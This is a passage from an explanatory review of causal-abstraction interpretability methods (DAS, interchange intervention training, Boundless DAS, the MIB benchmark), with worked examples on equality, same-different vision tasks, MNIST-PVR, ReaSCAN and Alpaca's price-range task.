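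This evidence is weaker than the result for equality. The test used only replacement words that were more general or more specific than the word they would be compared with, so a region that stored only how general each word is could pass. The paper's appendix also describes building the source sentences around a new pair of words, apparently the base's premise word and the replacement. If so, the source already has the relation that the swap should produce, and even a region that stored only the finished relation would pass. The equality test avoids this problem because its sources are unrelated to the base.

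Chance fit is also a bigger concern here. A rotation of 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 free parameters, but the researchers fitted it to 10,000 to 24,000 examples, and the table again reports scores on those same examples. The conclusion about word identities may well be right, but it needs a test in which the source's relation and the predicted relation often differ.

### Same or different in images

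Vision researchers have long debated whether neural networks can learn what "same" means. Convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, could do well on pictures similar to their training data but lost much of their accuracy on pictures that looked different. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes these earlier results and reports that such networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, in which training covers many related tasks.

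Vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches, have done better after extensive pretraining. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned one pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with captions. After fine-tuning on pairs of black squiggles, it averaged 97.8 per cent accuracy on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, but when fine-tuned on coloured shapes instead, it was at chance on squiggles. High accuracy on one set of images is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the relation in general.

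In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of such networks on two tasks. In the discrimination task, an image contains two objects, and the answer is "same" if they have the same shape and the same colour. There are 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the relational match-to-sample task, an image contains two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does. This is hierarchical equality again, but now the network has to find the objects and their properties in an image.

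The researchers fine-tuned networks that had the same design but different pretraining. They also tested the networks trained on discrimination, without further training, on realistic 3D scenes of two objects on a table.

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
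| ImageNet | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

### First the objects, then the comparison

Attention heads move information between a transformer's tokens. In the CLIP network, most heads in the first six layers move information between patches of the same object. Movement between the two objects of a pair peaks next. In the match-to-sample task, movement between the two pairs follows. Lepori and colleagues call the early part the perceptual stage and the later part the relational stage. The DINOv2 and ImageNet networks follow a similar order, while the DINO and MAE networks mix movement within and between objects throughout.

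To find out what the perceptual stage produces, the researchers used DAS to look for shape and colour in the vectors of each object's patches. If the base image shows a red square and a blue square, replacing the red square's colour with blue should change the answer to "same". For the discrimination task, they always chose a source image with the same answer as the base, here "different", so merely copying the source's answer would fail. Swaps from the wrong object in the source failed too. The correct swaps worked in the early layers, which means the CLIP network stores shape and colour in separate subspaces and uses both. From layer 5 onwards, swapping the objects' properties no longer worked.

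The match-to-sample version was less strict, because copying the answer would have given the right result about half the time. The researchers suggest this may be why its scores remain near 50 per cent in deeper layers.

The evidence so far concerns the things related. To test the comparison, the researchers wrote vectors that came from no single real object into the colour or shape subspaces of both objects. If the comparison works on any content, the network should treat two identical vectors as the same colour and two different ones as different colours. Adding the vectors of two real objects worked best, and averaging them worked somewhat less well. Vectors sampled to resemble real ones dimension by dimension had limited success, and purely random vectors had none. The comparison therefore does not depend on a memorised list of colours, but it works only on vectors fairly similar to those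 of real objects. In the hierarchical equality experiment, by contrast, the network had trained on random vectors, so new random vectors were similar to those it had already seen.

### A direction for "same"

Match-to-sample requires classifying each pair of objects as "same" or "different" before comparing the pairs. Lepori and colleagues trained probes to predict this classification from the objects' vectors, which gave them one direction for "same" and another for "different". They then added the "different" direction to a matching pair, or the "same" direction to a non-matching pair, and checked whether the network's final answer changed accordingly.

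In the CLIP network this worked reliably at layer 5, where movement of information within pairs peaks. Adding the direction that agreed with the pair's actual relation had little effect. In deeper layers the probes still decoded the relation from the objects' vectors almost perfectly, but adding the directions no longer changed the answers reliably, which indicates that the network no longer used the information there. Around this point, the objects' tokens increasingly exchange information with background tokens, which may hold the intermediate results from then on.

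Adding a fixed direction avoids the ambiguity of swapping in a vector from another image, which may carry over that image's objects. The direction is the same for every image, so it contains no particular objects, and adding it could not make two arbitrary objects alike. If it changes the answer from "different" to "same" for many distinct pairs, later layers must respond to something like a judgment of whether the objects match.

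The directions also worked in the DINOv2 network, but much less well in the ImageNet, DINO and MAE networks, even though these three got between 88 and 93 per cent of the match-to-sample test right. Halving or doubling the added vector did not help much in the ImageNet and DINO networks. The three networks may represent "same" in several ways for different kinds of objects, or in some form that a single direction misses. Either way, success on the task does not guarantee a single shared representation of the relation.

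### Do separate properties help?

The researchers fine-tuned the networks on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. Networks whose shape and colour swaps worked better were also more accurate on new images, new combinations of shape and colour, and new shapes and colours. This correlation is based on only six networks, five of them for match-to-sample. The CLIP and DINOv2 networks had also seen far more images than the others, which could explain both their separate subspaces and their accuracy.

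A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained networks from scratch with up to two extra loss terms. The disentanglement loss encouraged separate subspaces for shape and colour, and the pipeline loss encouraged attention first within objects, then within pairs, then between pairs. The networks again trained on only two colours per shape.

| Extra loss | Discrimination, test | Match-to-sample, test | Match-to-sample, new combinations |
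|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Disentanglement | 94.6% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Pipeline | 93.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss was enough for discrimination, but match-to-sample required both. With the pipeline loss alone, the network reached 66.1 per cent on its training images and stayed at chance on the test images. In further runs, the full combination scored 91.4 per cent. Removing the part that encourages attention within pairs reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the part that encourages attention within objects lowered it by only a few points. So for networks of this size and this amount of training data, good object representations and a separate comparison step both matter.

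Having two stages is not sufficient for high accuracy on every kind of image. The DINOv2 network also goes through two stages on the realistic scenes, but its accuracy there was 48.0 per cent.

### What later studies add

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, help to explain why some networks learn a relation and others don't. They varied how much the internal representations of a simple feed-forward network changed as it was trained to compare two objects. When the representations change a lot, which they call rich learning, each neuron's weights for the two objects become either equal or opposite. A neuron with opposite weights responds to the difference between the objects, so it gives zero when they match, much like the neurons in the hand-built network above.

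Their approximate formula predicts about 97 per cent accuracy on new objects after training on only five, regardless of how many values describe each object. When the representations hardly change ("lazy" learning), the network relies on statistical differences between matching and non-matching pairs, and the number of training objects it needs can grow with the square of the number of values per object. Rich learning also helped on three visual same-different tasks, although the richest setting did worst on photographs, possibly because of overfitting. The outcome of the hierarchical equality experiment may therefore depend on how the network was trained, as well as on the task and the network's design.

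The vision transformer study also simplified the perceptual stage, because every object fitted neatly into one patch or a block of four. In ordinary photographs, a network must first group patches into objects. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that probes can detect whether two patches belong to the same object, but did not establish that this information affects performance on other tasks. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal fades with the distance between patches before levelling off, and that it is weaker for large objects, differences that a single accuracy figure for all patches does not show.

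Vision-language models, which process image tokens as well as text, show a similar division between recognising objects and relating them. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) disabled parts of such models and compared the effects on right and wrong answers. Errors in a single spatial judgement mostly involved processing at the objects' tokens. When the relation was one step in a longer question, errors also involved later layers' access to information about the objects.

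*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models match images by the relation between objects or by the objects themselves. A model sees two example images labelled with a made-up word and must pick which of two further images the word also fits. One repeats the examples' pattern, such as small-large-small, with new objects, and the other reuses the examples' objects but breaks the pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the pattern, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 32 per cent of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43 per cent. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the two smaller models chose the pattern in 83 and almost 100 per cent of trials respectively.

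In the larger open models, early layers represented the examples as more similar to the image with the same objects, and later layers represented them as more similar to the image with the same pattern. This resembles the order that Lepori and colleagues found, but here the early object similarity favours the wrong image if the goal is to match the pattern. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did not show this shift, and it chose between the images at chance.

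Minegishi and colleagues swapped the outputs of single attention heads between two versions of a trial, one with the pattern in image A and one with it in image B. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. However, the two versions also have different answers, so a head that carried only the letter A or B would have the same effect. In the open model Gemma-4-26B, the strongest such head is in one of the last layers, where the answer is probably nearly ready. Disabling the model's top three heads harmed performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles without lettered answers, more than disabling three random heads did. That makes it less likely that the heads carry only a letter, but it doesn't show that they represent the relation.

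The same three heads were necessary only for direct answers. Disabling them reduced Gemma-4-26B's accuracy from 100 per cent to chance, but when the model wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 100 per cent with the heads still disabled. Each condition had only 60 judgements, but the difference is too large to be noise. A model may therefore have more than one way to arrive at a relation, and a causal model that fits its direct answers may not describe what it does when it reasons in words.

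## What happens when the expected structure is trained into a network?

A researcher who already knows which procedure a network should follow can build that procedure into training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* by making swaps part of training, so that the network's weights change whenever a swap has the wrong effect. They called the method interchange intervention training (IIT) and tried it on three tasks involving images and language.

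### Swapping during training

IIT and DAS use the same swaps, and both take their labels from the causal model. DAS freezes the network and learns where it represents a variable. IIT instead fixes the location in advance and trains the network to represent the variable there.

1. Write the causal model and choose the neurons that are to hold each variable.
2. Draw a base and a source from the training data, swap a variable in the causal model, and keep its answer as the label.
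3. Make the same swap in the network, at the chosen neurons.
4. Compare the output with the label and adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference.

For a variable X aligned with location L, the loss adds up these differences over pairs of inputs:

IIT loss = Σ Loss( N(b; L ← s), C(b; X ← s) )

Researchers usually add the ordinary training loss on unaltered inputs.

The 2022 paper illustrates one training step with another small network for logical conjunction:

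h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2

h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.50 x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1

The network answers "true" if its output is positive, and it gets all four inputs right. The causal model again has one variable for each input, aligned with h1 and h2. With 16 pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. The network's answer matches the causal model's on 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25 per cent.

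In one failure, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the base's first variable with the source's makes both variables true, so the label is "true". The network takes h1 = 0.45 from the source and keeps h2 = 0.50 from the base, which gives −0.05, or "false".

The training step passes the correction back from the output to h1 and h2, and from each into the run that produced its value. The value of h1 came from the source run, in which only x1 was on, so the weight from x1 to h1 rises from 0.45 to 0.50. The value of h2 came from the base run, in which only x2 was on, so the weight from x2 to h2 rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The two weights of 0.05 don't change, because each was multiplied by zero. In a deeper network, the layers below the swap are used in both runs, so their weights receive a correction from each.

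The step also changes the output weights slightly and moves the constant from −1 to −0.95. The same swap now gives +0.13, and all 32 swaps agree with the causal model.

### What zero loss guarantees

If the IIT loss summed over all pairs of inputs is zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. The loss on a pair is never negative, so every pair must have zero loss. A pair has zero loss only if the network's answer matches the causal model's, so the two agree on every swap, as abstraction requires.

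A network can satisfy the abstraction perfectly without reaching zero loss, because abstraction depends only on the network's answers, while the loss also depends on how confidently it gives them. In the conjunction example, one step brought IIA to 100 per cent, but the standard logistic loss on the pair above fell only from about 0.72 to 0.63. It is convenient in practice that abstraction does not require zero loss, since a network with finite outputs can approach zero on such a loss but never reach it.

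The guarantee is also limited to one variable at a time, with the rest of the causal model treated as a single step, and it requires every possible pair. In practice, training uses only a sample of pairs from the training data, so experiments are needed to test whether the structure holds on other inputs.

### Digits that point to other digits

In MNIST-PVR (pointer-value retrieval), each image contains four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9.

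The training grids never have 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test grids put digits in places where the network has never seen them.

The causal model has four intermediate variables, one for the digit in each quadrant, and a rule that returns the digit the pointer selects. It does not specify how to recognise a digit. Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and aligned each variable with the quadrant of an early layer that corresponds to its part of the image. Aligning the variables with later layers did not work as well.

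They compared IIT with two other ways to use the same causal model. Multi-task training adds a small classifier that predicts the digit in each quadrant from that quadrant's internal state. The classifier works like a probe, except that its errors also update the network. Data augmentation makes the swap in the image itself, by pasting a random quadrant of one grid into a random quadrant of another and using the causal model to label the result.

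| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test | IIA, training data | IIA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

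Ordinary training gave lower test accuracy than guessing, which would be right about one time in ten. A likely reason is that in training the answer was never 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer selected the top right, so a network could learn to rule those answers out.

The same network had an IIA of 88.8 per cent on training data, although it was not trained to keep the quadrants separate. Geiger and colleagues credit the convolutions, which preserve the location of information from layer to layer. The figure also includes many easy cases. If researchers swap all four quadrants equally often, half of the swaps replace a digit that the pointer does not select, so they should not change the output. Any structure the network had on the training grids mostly disappeared on the test grids.

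The last row of the table shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of swaps. In an ordinary interchange intervention, the top-right state of the base can only be replaced by the top-right state of the source. Sources are training grids too, so no swap puts a 2 there. A typed swap treats the four variables as the same type, so a state can move between them. The state for a 2 at the bottom left can then replace the one at the top right, and the causal model supplies the right answer. Without typed swaps, accuracy on the test fell to 0.09 per cent even though IIA on the training data was 99.5 per cent, so a near-perfect IIA on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee accuracy on another.

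The causal model's variables are digits, but the aligned layer in ResNet18 comes after a single convolution, so a swap there moves a patch of barely processed image. The high IIA is good evidence that the trained network treats the quadrants as interchangeable parts and applies the pointer rule to them, but it is not good evidence that the network has recognised the digits by that layer.

### Following commands in a grid world

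ReaSCAN is a navigation task. The network receives a written command, such as "walk to the yellow square cautiously", and a grid containing an agent and several objects. It must produce the whole sequence of actions correctly.

The causal model reads the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object that fits, computes the horizontal and vertical distances from the agent, and outputs the actions. The CNN-LSTM network encodes the grid with a convolutional network and the command with an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence step by step), and a second LSTM produces the actions. The vector for the command's noun has 75 dimensions, and the researchers assigned 25 each to size, colour and shape. They divided the second LSTM's 100-dimensional starting state between the two distances.

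They tested the network on four kinds of input that they had kept out of training:

- **Novel colour:** commands about yellow squares, after training on yellow circles and red squares.
- **Novel size:** commands about small cylinders, after training on big cylinders and small squares.
- **Novel direction:** targets to the south-west of the agent.
- **Novel length:** routes of 11 to 13 actions, after training on routes of at most 10.

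Each cell gives accuracy, then IIA, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Novel colour | Novel size | Novel direction | Novel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% / 44.3% | 41.7% / 35.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 5.7% / 0.3% |
| Multi-task | 76.9% / 68.4% | 39.5% / 45.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.1% / 0.2% |
| IIT | 74.1% / 70.6% | 65.7% / 65.2% | 0.3% / 5.2% | 10.2% / 4.8% |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4% / 70.7% | 74.8% / 75.3% | 14.7% / 11.8% | 25.8% / 8.5% |

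IIT helped most with the novel size. For the novel colour, multi-task training did about as well, and it raised IIA by 24 points without any swaps. Training a network to make a property readable at some location can therefore lead it to use the property from there, though this did not happen on MNIST-PVR.

The results for direction and length remain poor even with both methods. This may be partly because the causal model separates colour from size and shape, but treats the step from distances to actions as one operation and doesn't represent how to build a route. Swaps could in principle supply the missing direction. If the base has its target to the south-east and the source has its target to the north-west, swapping the horizontal distance puts the target to the south-west. IIT alone still scored 0.3 per cent on the direction test. The choice of alignment and the way examples were paired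 also affected the results considerably.

### Right answers without the expected relation

The third task was MQNLI, the artificial inference dataset. BERT had scored 88.5 per cent on it and partly matched the natural logic tree without any training on swaps. Geiger and colleagues then tried to train one of the tree's relations into BERT.

The researchers chose the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. For example, if the premise is "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and the hypothesis is "some angry baker does not eat some bread", the relation is entailment, because "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The causal model computes this relation, then combines it with the subjects and the "not" to reach "contradiction". They aligned the relation with the vector for the premise's verb and ran the experiment separately at layers 0, 2, 4,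 6, 8 and 10.

IIT brought both accuracy and IIA to nearly 100 per cent from layer 6 onwards, but results were worse at earlier layers. The relation depends on up to ten words across the two sentences, so the first few layers may not have combined information from enough of them at the verb.

Data augmentation, which replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another, also produced nearly perfect answers, but the network's IIA was very low. The network had learned the task without representing the relation where the researchers looked for it.

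The augmented network may still compute the relation elsewhere, since nothing in its training favours the verb's vector, which the researchers had picked in advance. On MNIST-PVR, augmentation did produce a high IIA, probably because convolutions keep information about each quadrant in place. BERT's attention can move information anywhere, so BERT has many more ways to get the right answers.

The comparison with augmentation also helps show how much the internal structure itself improves accuracy. Both methods use the causal model to label combinations missing from the training data, so some of IIT's advantage over ordinary training comes from extra information about the answers. IIT beat augmentation by three points on MNIST-PVR, where the results include no measure of variation between runs, and by almost nothing on MQNLI. The paper includes no augmentation result for ReaSCAN. There is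 therefore stronger evidence that IIT makes a network's workings match a chosen description than that this match makes the network more accurate.

### Parts of the network outside the alignment

Even a perfect IIA doesn't show what the rest of the network is doing. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three units, only one of them aligned with the causal model. The aligned unit computes 3x + 2, the other two compute x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. Every answer is right, and every swap of the aligned unit has the predicted effect, because the other two units cancel out. But swapping just one of those two changes the answer, although the causal model gives them no role.

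The same thing happened in trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues used a tool called Tracr to turn small programs into transformers with known workings, then used these as causal models for training more realistic transformers. With ordinary IIT, the trained networks reached an IIA of 100 per cent, yet swapping activations outside the alignment often changed their answers.

Strict IIT adds a loss for states that no variable is aligned with. It swaps one of these states and penalises any change from the correct answer to the base input. This removed most of the unwanted effects. However, some of these states still affected the output when the researchers set them to zero, so the training had made the network robust to swaps but not to every kind of intervention. The resulting benchmark has 86 transformers, and researchers use it to check whether tools for finding a network's procedure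 identify the right one.

The method often fails even when the causal model is correct by construction. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied strict IIT to 30 further programs, of which only eight were usable. In 21 cases the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one program took too long to compile.

### When the causal model may be wrong

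IIT requires someone to supply the causal model and the alignment. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts it on this point with a method in which a network learns from the effects of interventions on itself. The three tasks from 2022 suited IIT well because their designers had written the rules.

Spelling is a similar case outside artificial logic. Language models process text as tokens that often span several letters, so their input doesn't directly show the individual letters. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a causal model with one variable per letter and trained the language model T5 to store each letter in its own 16 dimensions of an early layer. They allowed swaps between the representations of letters at different positions, so that an "e" would have a similar representation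 wherever it appeared.

For tokens absent from the training data, Huang and colleagues could assemble a representation by writing in the average vector for each letter. Accuracy on words with such tokens rose from 2.9 to 72.6 per cent for unscrambling and from 0.3 to 28.0 per cent for reversing strings. Models that read one letter at a time still did far better at reversal, at 97 to 99 per cent. T5 without IIT had no letter vectors to write in, so the gains reflect both the trained structure and the researchers' use of it. They also warned that IIT is likely to amplify any bias in the causal model. A causal model of the letters in a word has little room for such bias.

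The evidence from medicine is less certain. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) trained a network to predict blood sugar after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model was a well-known simulator with 13 variables, including sugar in the stomach and insulin in the liver. The body regulates blood sugar through feedback, but their version of IIT needed a causal model without loops, so they removed two loops from the simulator.

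With this simplified simulator as the causal model, IIT reduced the typical error by about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes and about 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes. The gains were smaller at 60 and 120 minutes, and the results of the ten runs with and without IIT overlapped. With the loops restored, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time. All the patients were also simulated, so a lower error means closer agreement with the simulator and perhaps not with real people.

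Esponera and Cinà state that IIT will align a network with a wrong causal model just as it does with a right one. They left testing this with deliberate mistakes to future work. A low IIT loss or a high IIA cannot reveal such mistakes, because both are calculated using the causal model's answers as the correct ones. Detecting them requires data from outside the causal model, such as measurements from patients.

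### Using another network as the causal model

The software library *pyvene* (2024) made it easier to apply IIT to existing language models such as GPT-2, but someone still has to write the causal model by hand. Nobody knows what that causal model should be for a classifier that judges whether a meme is offensive. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using the classifier itself in place of a hand-written causal model.

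The researchers wanted to explain in words the answers of frozen classifiers that take in both an image and text. A small language model, GPT-2, receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and writes an explanation. Another component turns GPT-2's output back into a representation and passes it to a copy of the classifier's final layers. During training, the researchers swap the same random 20 per cent of neurons in the original layers and the copy, and penalise differences between the two outputs. They also push the two sets of weights towards similar values.

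The method was tested with four classifiers on three datasets, which cover detecting hateful memes, answering questions about pictures, and judging whether a picture entails a sentence. The main score combines how often the explainer produces a usable answer with how well that answer matches the classifier's after a change to the representation. The full method had the best score in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. For one classifier on the memes, it scored 52.7, against 18.2 for the next best version, but some other gains were only a point or two. The versions without swaps also lacked the penalty on differing weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the swaps.

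The score measures whether the explainer reaches the same answer as the classifier, not whether it gives the classifier's reason. One classifier was asked whether a storm was going on in a picture. It answered "yes", and the explainer wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relied on a superficial shortcut. To test this, one would have to give the classifier a colour version and see whether its answer changes.

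## Do large language models use simple procedures for numbers and multiple-choice questions?

Most of the case studies so far used small networks, or networks that researchers had trained on the task under study. A general-purpose language model learns many tasks, and its internal vectors are longer, so it could store a variable in many more places. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, looked for a simple procedure inside Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, without training it further. Alpaca's developers had made it by training an existing model, LLaMA, to follow instructions.

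### Four ways to check a price

The researchers told Alpaca to answer "yes" if a price lay between two given amounts and "no" otherwise. Prices ran from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. The two bounds were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider ranges. It answered 85 per cent of the remaining prompts correctly.

Several short procedures solve this task. One checks whether the price is above the lower bound, stores the result as a true-or-false variable, and does everything else in a single step. Another stores two such variables, one for each bound. A third calculates the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of that midpoint. A fourth stores the whole range as a single variable and compares the price with it at the end.

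All four causal models give the same answers on ordinary prompts, but they can predict different answers after a swap. Suppose the base prompt has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and a price of 7.00, and the source prompt has a range of 1.00 to 5.00 and a price of 0.50, so the right answer to both is "no".

| Causal model | Variable swapped | Value in base | Value from source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
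| Lower bound only | Is the price above the lower bound? | true | false | no |
| Both bounds | Is the price below the upper bound? | false | true | yes |
| Midpoint | Midpoint of the range | 4.00 | 3.00 | no |
| Whole range | The range | 2.00 to 6.00 | 1.00 to 5.00 | no |

Only the model with both bounds predicts "yes" here. The base's price is above its lower bound and the source's price is below its upper bound, so after the swap both checks are true. Neither prompt has "yes" as its answer, so Alpaca could not produce it by copying an answer from either one.

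### Learning how many dimensions a variable needs

Each of Alpaca's vectors has 4,096 dimensions, so trying every possible size for a variable's subspace with ordinary DAS would take thousands of searches at each location. Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation.

The method turns the edges of the subspace into quantities that gradient descent can adjust. After the rotation, the dimensions stand in a fixed order, and a variable gets those between two boundaries, b1 and b2. Dimension number k receives the weight

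m(k) = sigmoid((k − b1) / β) × sigmoid((b2 − k) / β)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside them. Each rotated dimension then becomes a mixture of base and source:

new value = (1 − m(k)) × base value + m(k) × source value

The temperature β controls how blurred the boundaries are. With boundaries at 0 and 200 and a temperature of 50, dimension 300 still takes about 12 per cent of its value from the source. Moving a boundary slightly therefore changes the output slightly, and gradient descent uses that change to determine which way to move the boundary. At a temperature of 5, the source's share in dimension 300 is practically zero. The researchers gradually lower the temperature during training, and for the final test they set every weight to exactly 0 or 1, which makes the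 operation an ordinary swap.

In the successful searches, each variable's subspace took up 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. IIA stayed stable as the subspace shrank. But a single direction could store a true-or-false value, so these subspaces may well hold other information too.

### Which procedure fits Alpaca

Wu and colleagues ran the search at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. For each location, they reported the best of three runs. The table shows the highest IIA at any location, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

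| Causal model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | 90% | 50% |
| Both bounds | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Whole range | 72% | 60% |

For both causal models that check bounds, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reaches 85 per cent, Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. IIA can exceed this accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the network into a state from which it answers better. The two causal models are compatible, since the one with a single variable is a coarser description of the one with two.

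The gap between the causal model with both bounds and the other two is larger than it looks from the raw figures. On a scale where the random rotation is 0 and Alpaca's accuracy is 1, the model with both bounds scores about 1.0, the one with the whole range about 0.5 and the one with the midpoint 0.4. A score of 0.5 is above the random baseline, but with only two possible answers, a network that checks bounds will often match the wrong causal model's prediction.

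The swaps succeeded mainly in a few places. For both bounds, IIA was 83 per cent at layer 10 on a token shortly after the price. It fell on the next four tokens, then was high again in later layers at the last token of the prompt. The researchers concluded that Alpaca finishes the checks around layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer. The pattern fits that account, but swapping at each location separately does not trace the copying.

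The negative result for the midpoint and the whole range applies only to the positions the researchers searched. Alpaca reads from left to right, and the two bounds come before the price, at positions they did not search. The tokens of the bounds must carry the range in some form, because Alpaca could not do the task otherwise. The study found that by the time Alpaca has read the price, it passes on the results of two comparisons much more clearly than a midpoint or a range.

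### Changing the prompt

A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has more than 8 million free parameters, so a search might find a match by chance. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave LLaMA random weights, which left it unable to do the task, and ran Boundless DAS on its first layer. IIA reached 69 per cent at some tokens, hardly better than the 66 per cent from always predicting the most common answer. The search could also find a subspace that pushed this random network towards the words "dog" and "give". When the researchers changed the prompts or the random weights, IIA fell to zero.

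They then changed the prompts for Alpaca. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across layers and tokens, between the new IIA scores and the original ones.

| Prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those Alpaca gets right | 100% | 88% | 0.99 |
| Only those Alpaca gets wrong | 0% | 71% | 0.84 |
| Fixed range, 5.49 to 8.49 | 94% | 94% | 0.97 |
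| Same rotation, range 2.51 to 5.51 | 95% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 84% | 83% | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 83% | 0.87 |

The hardest of these tests uses a new price range. Wu and colleagues learned the rotation for the lower-bound check on the range from 5.49 to 8.49, then applied it unchanged to the new range. A price of 4.00 fails the check in the first range but passes it in the second, so a subspace that recorded only whether the price was above 5.49 should have done badly on the new range. The subspace performed as well as before, which is good evidence that it holds the result of comparing the price with the lower bound.

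With "True" and "False", the scores dropped mainly at the last token in the top layers. Those layers probably mix the result of the checks with the words Alpaca is about to write. Leaving those layers out raised the correlation to 0.92.

The result for wrong answers is harder to interpret. The researchers infer that Alpaca uses the same mechanism and narrowly misses the right output, because an IIA of 71 per cent is far above its accuracy of zero on these prompts. But the IIA expected by chance is above zero. A swap with no effect leaves the wrong answer in place, and that answer matches the prediction whenever the causal model says the swap should reverse the right one. The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence for their conclusion.

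### Comparing methods on the same tasks

The Alpaca study, like the earlier ones, used its own task, causal models and pairs of inputs, so it is hard to tell whether a better score comes from a better method or an easier problem. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, has fixed tasks, variables and pairs of inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how MIB works and reports the scores of a public competition based on it.

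MIB has one track for finding which components of a network a task needs and another for locating causal variables. In the causal variable track, entrants submit an alignment map, its inverse, and a list of the dimensions that hold the variable. The organisers run the swaps and calculate IIA. They keep one test set private, so nobody can fit a map to the pairs used for scoring.

The tasks are simple ones that earlier studies had used:

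- In multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, the variables are the position of the right choice and its letter.
- In two-digit addition, the variable is the carry from the units column. For 27 + 15, replacing the carry of 1 with a 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32.
- A dataset called RAVEL asks for facts about cities, and the variables are a city's country, continent and language. Moving Tokyo's country into a run on Paris should change France to Japan but leave the continent as Europe.
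- Indirect object identification asks who receives something, as in "Ana and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ana".

School science questions complete the set. Nobody entered the competition for these or for indirect objects, so the comparison below covers the other three.

The benchmark uses GPT-2 small and three models from 2024: Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Qwen-2.5 with half a billion. It includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers can inspect their internals and swap any part of them.

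### From a position to a letter

One of MIB's multiple-choice prompts contains the statement that a box is brown and a question about the box's colour. A model might first find the position of "brown" among the choices and then look up the letter at that position. The position would serve as a pointer, a simple form of binding.

Testing for the pointer requires a source in which an answer's position does not match its usual letter. For example, the source could state that a pen is red and label its choices differently.

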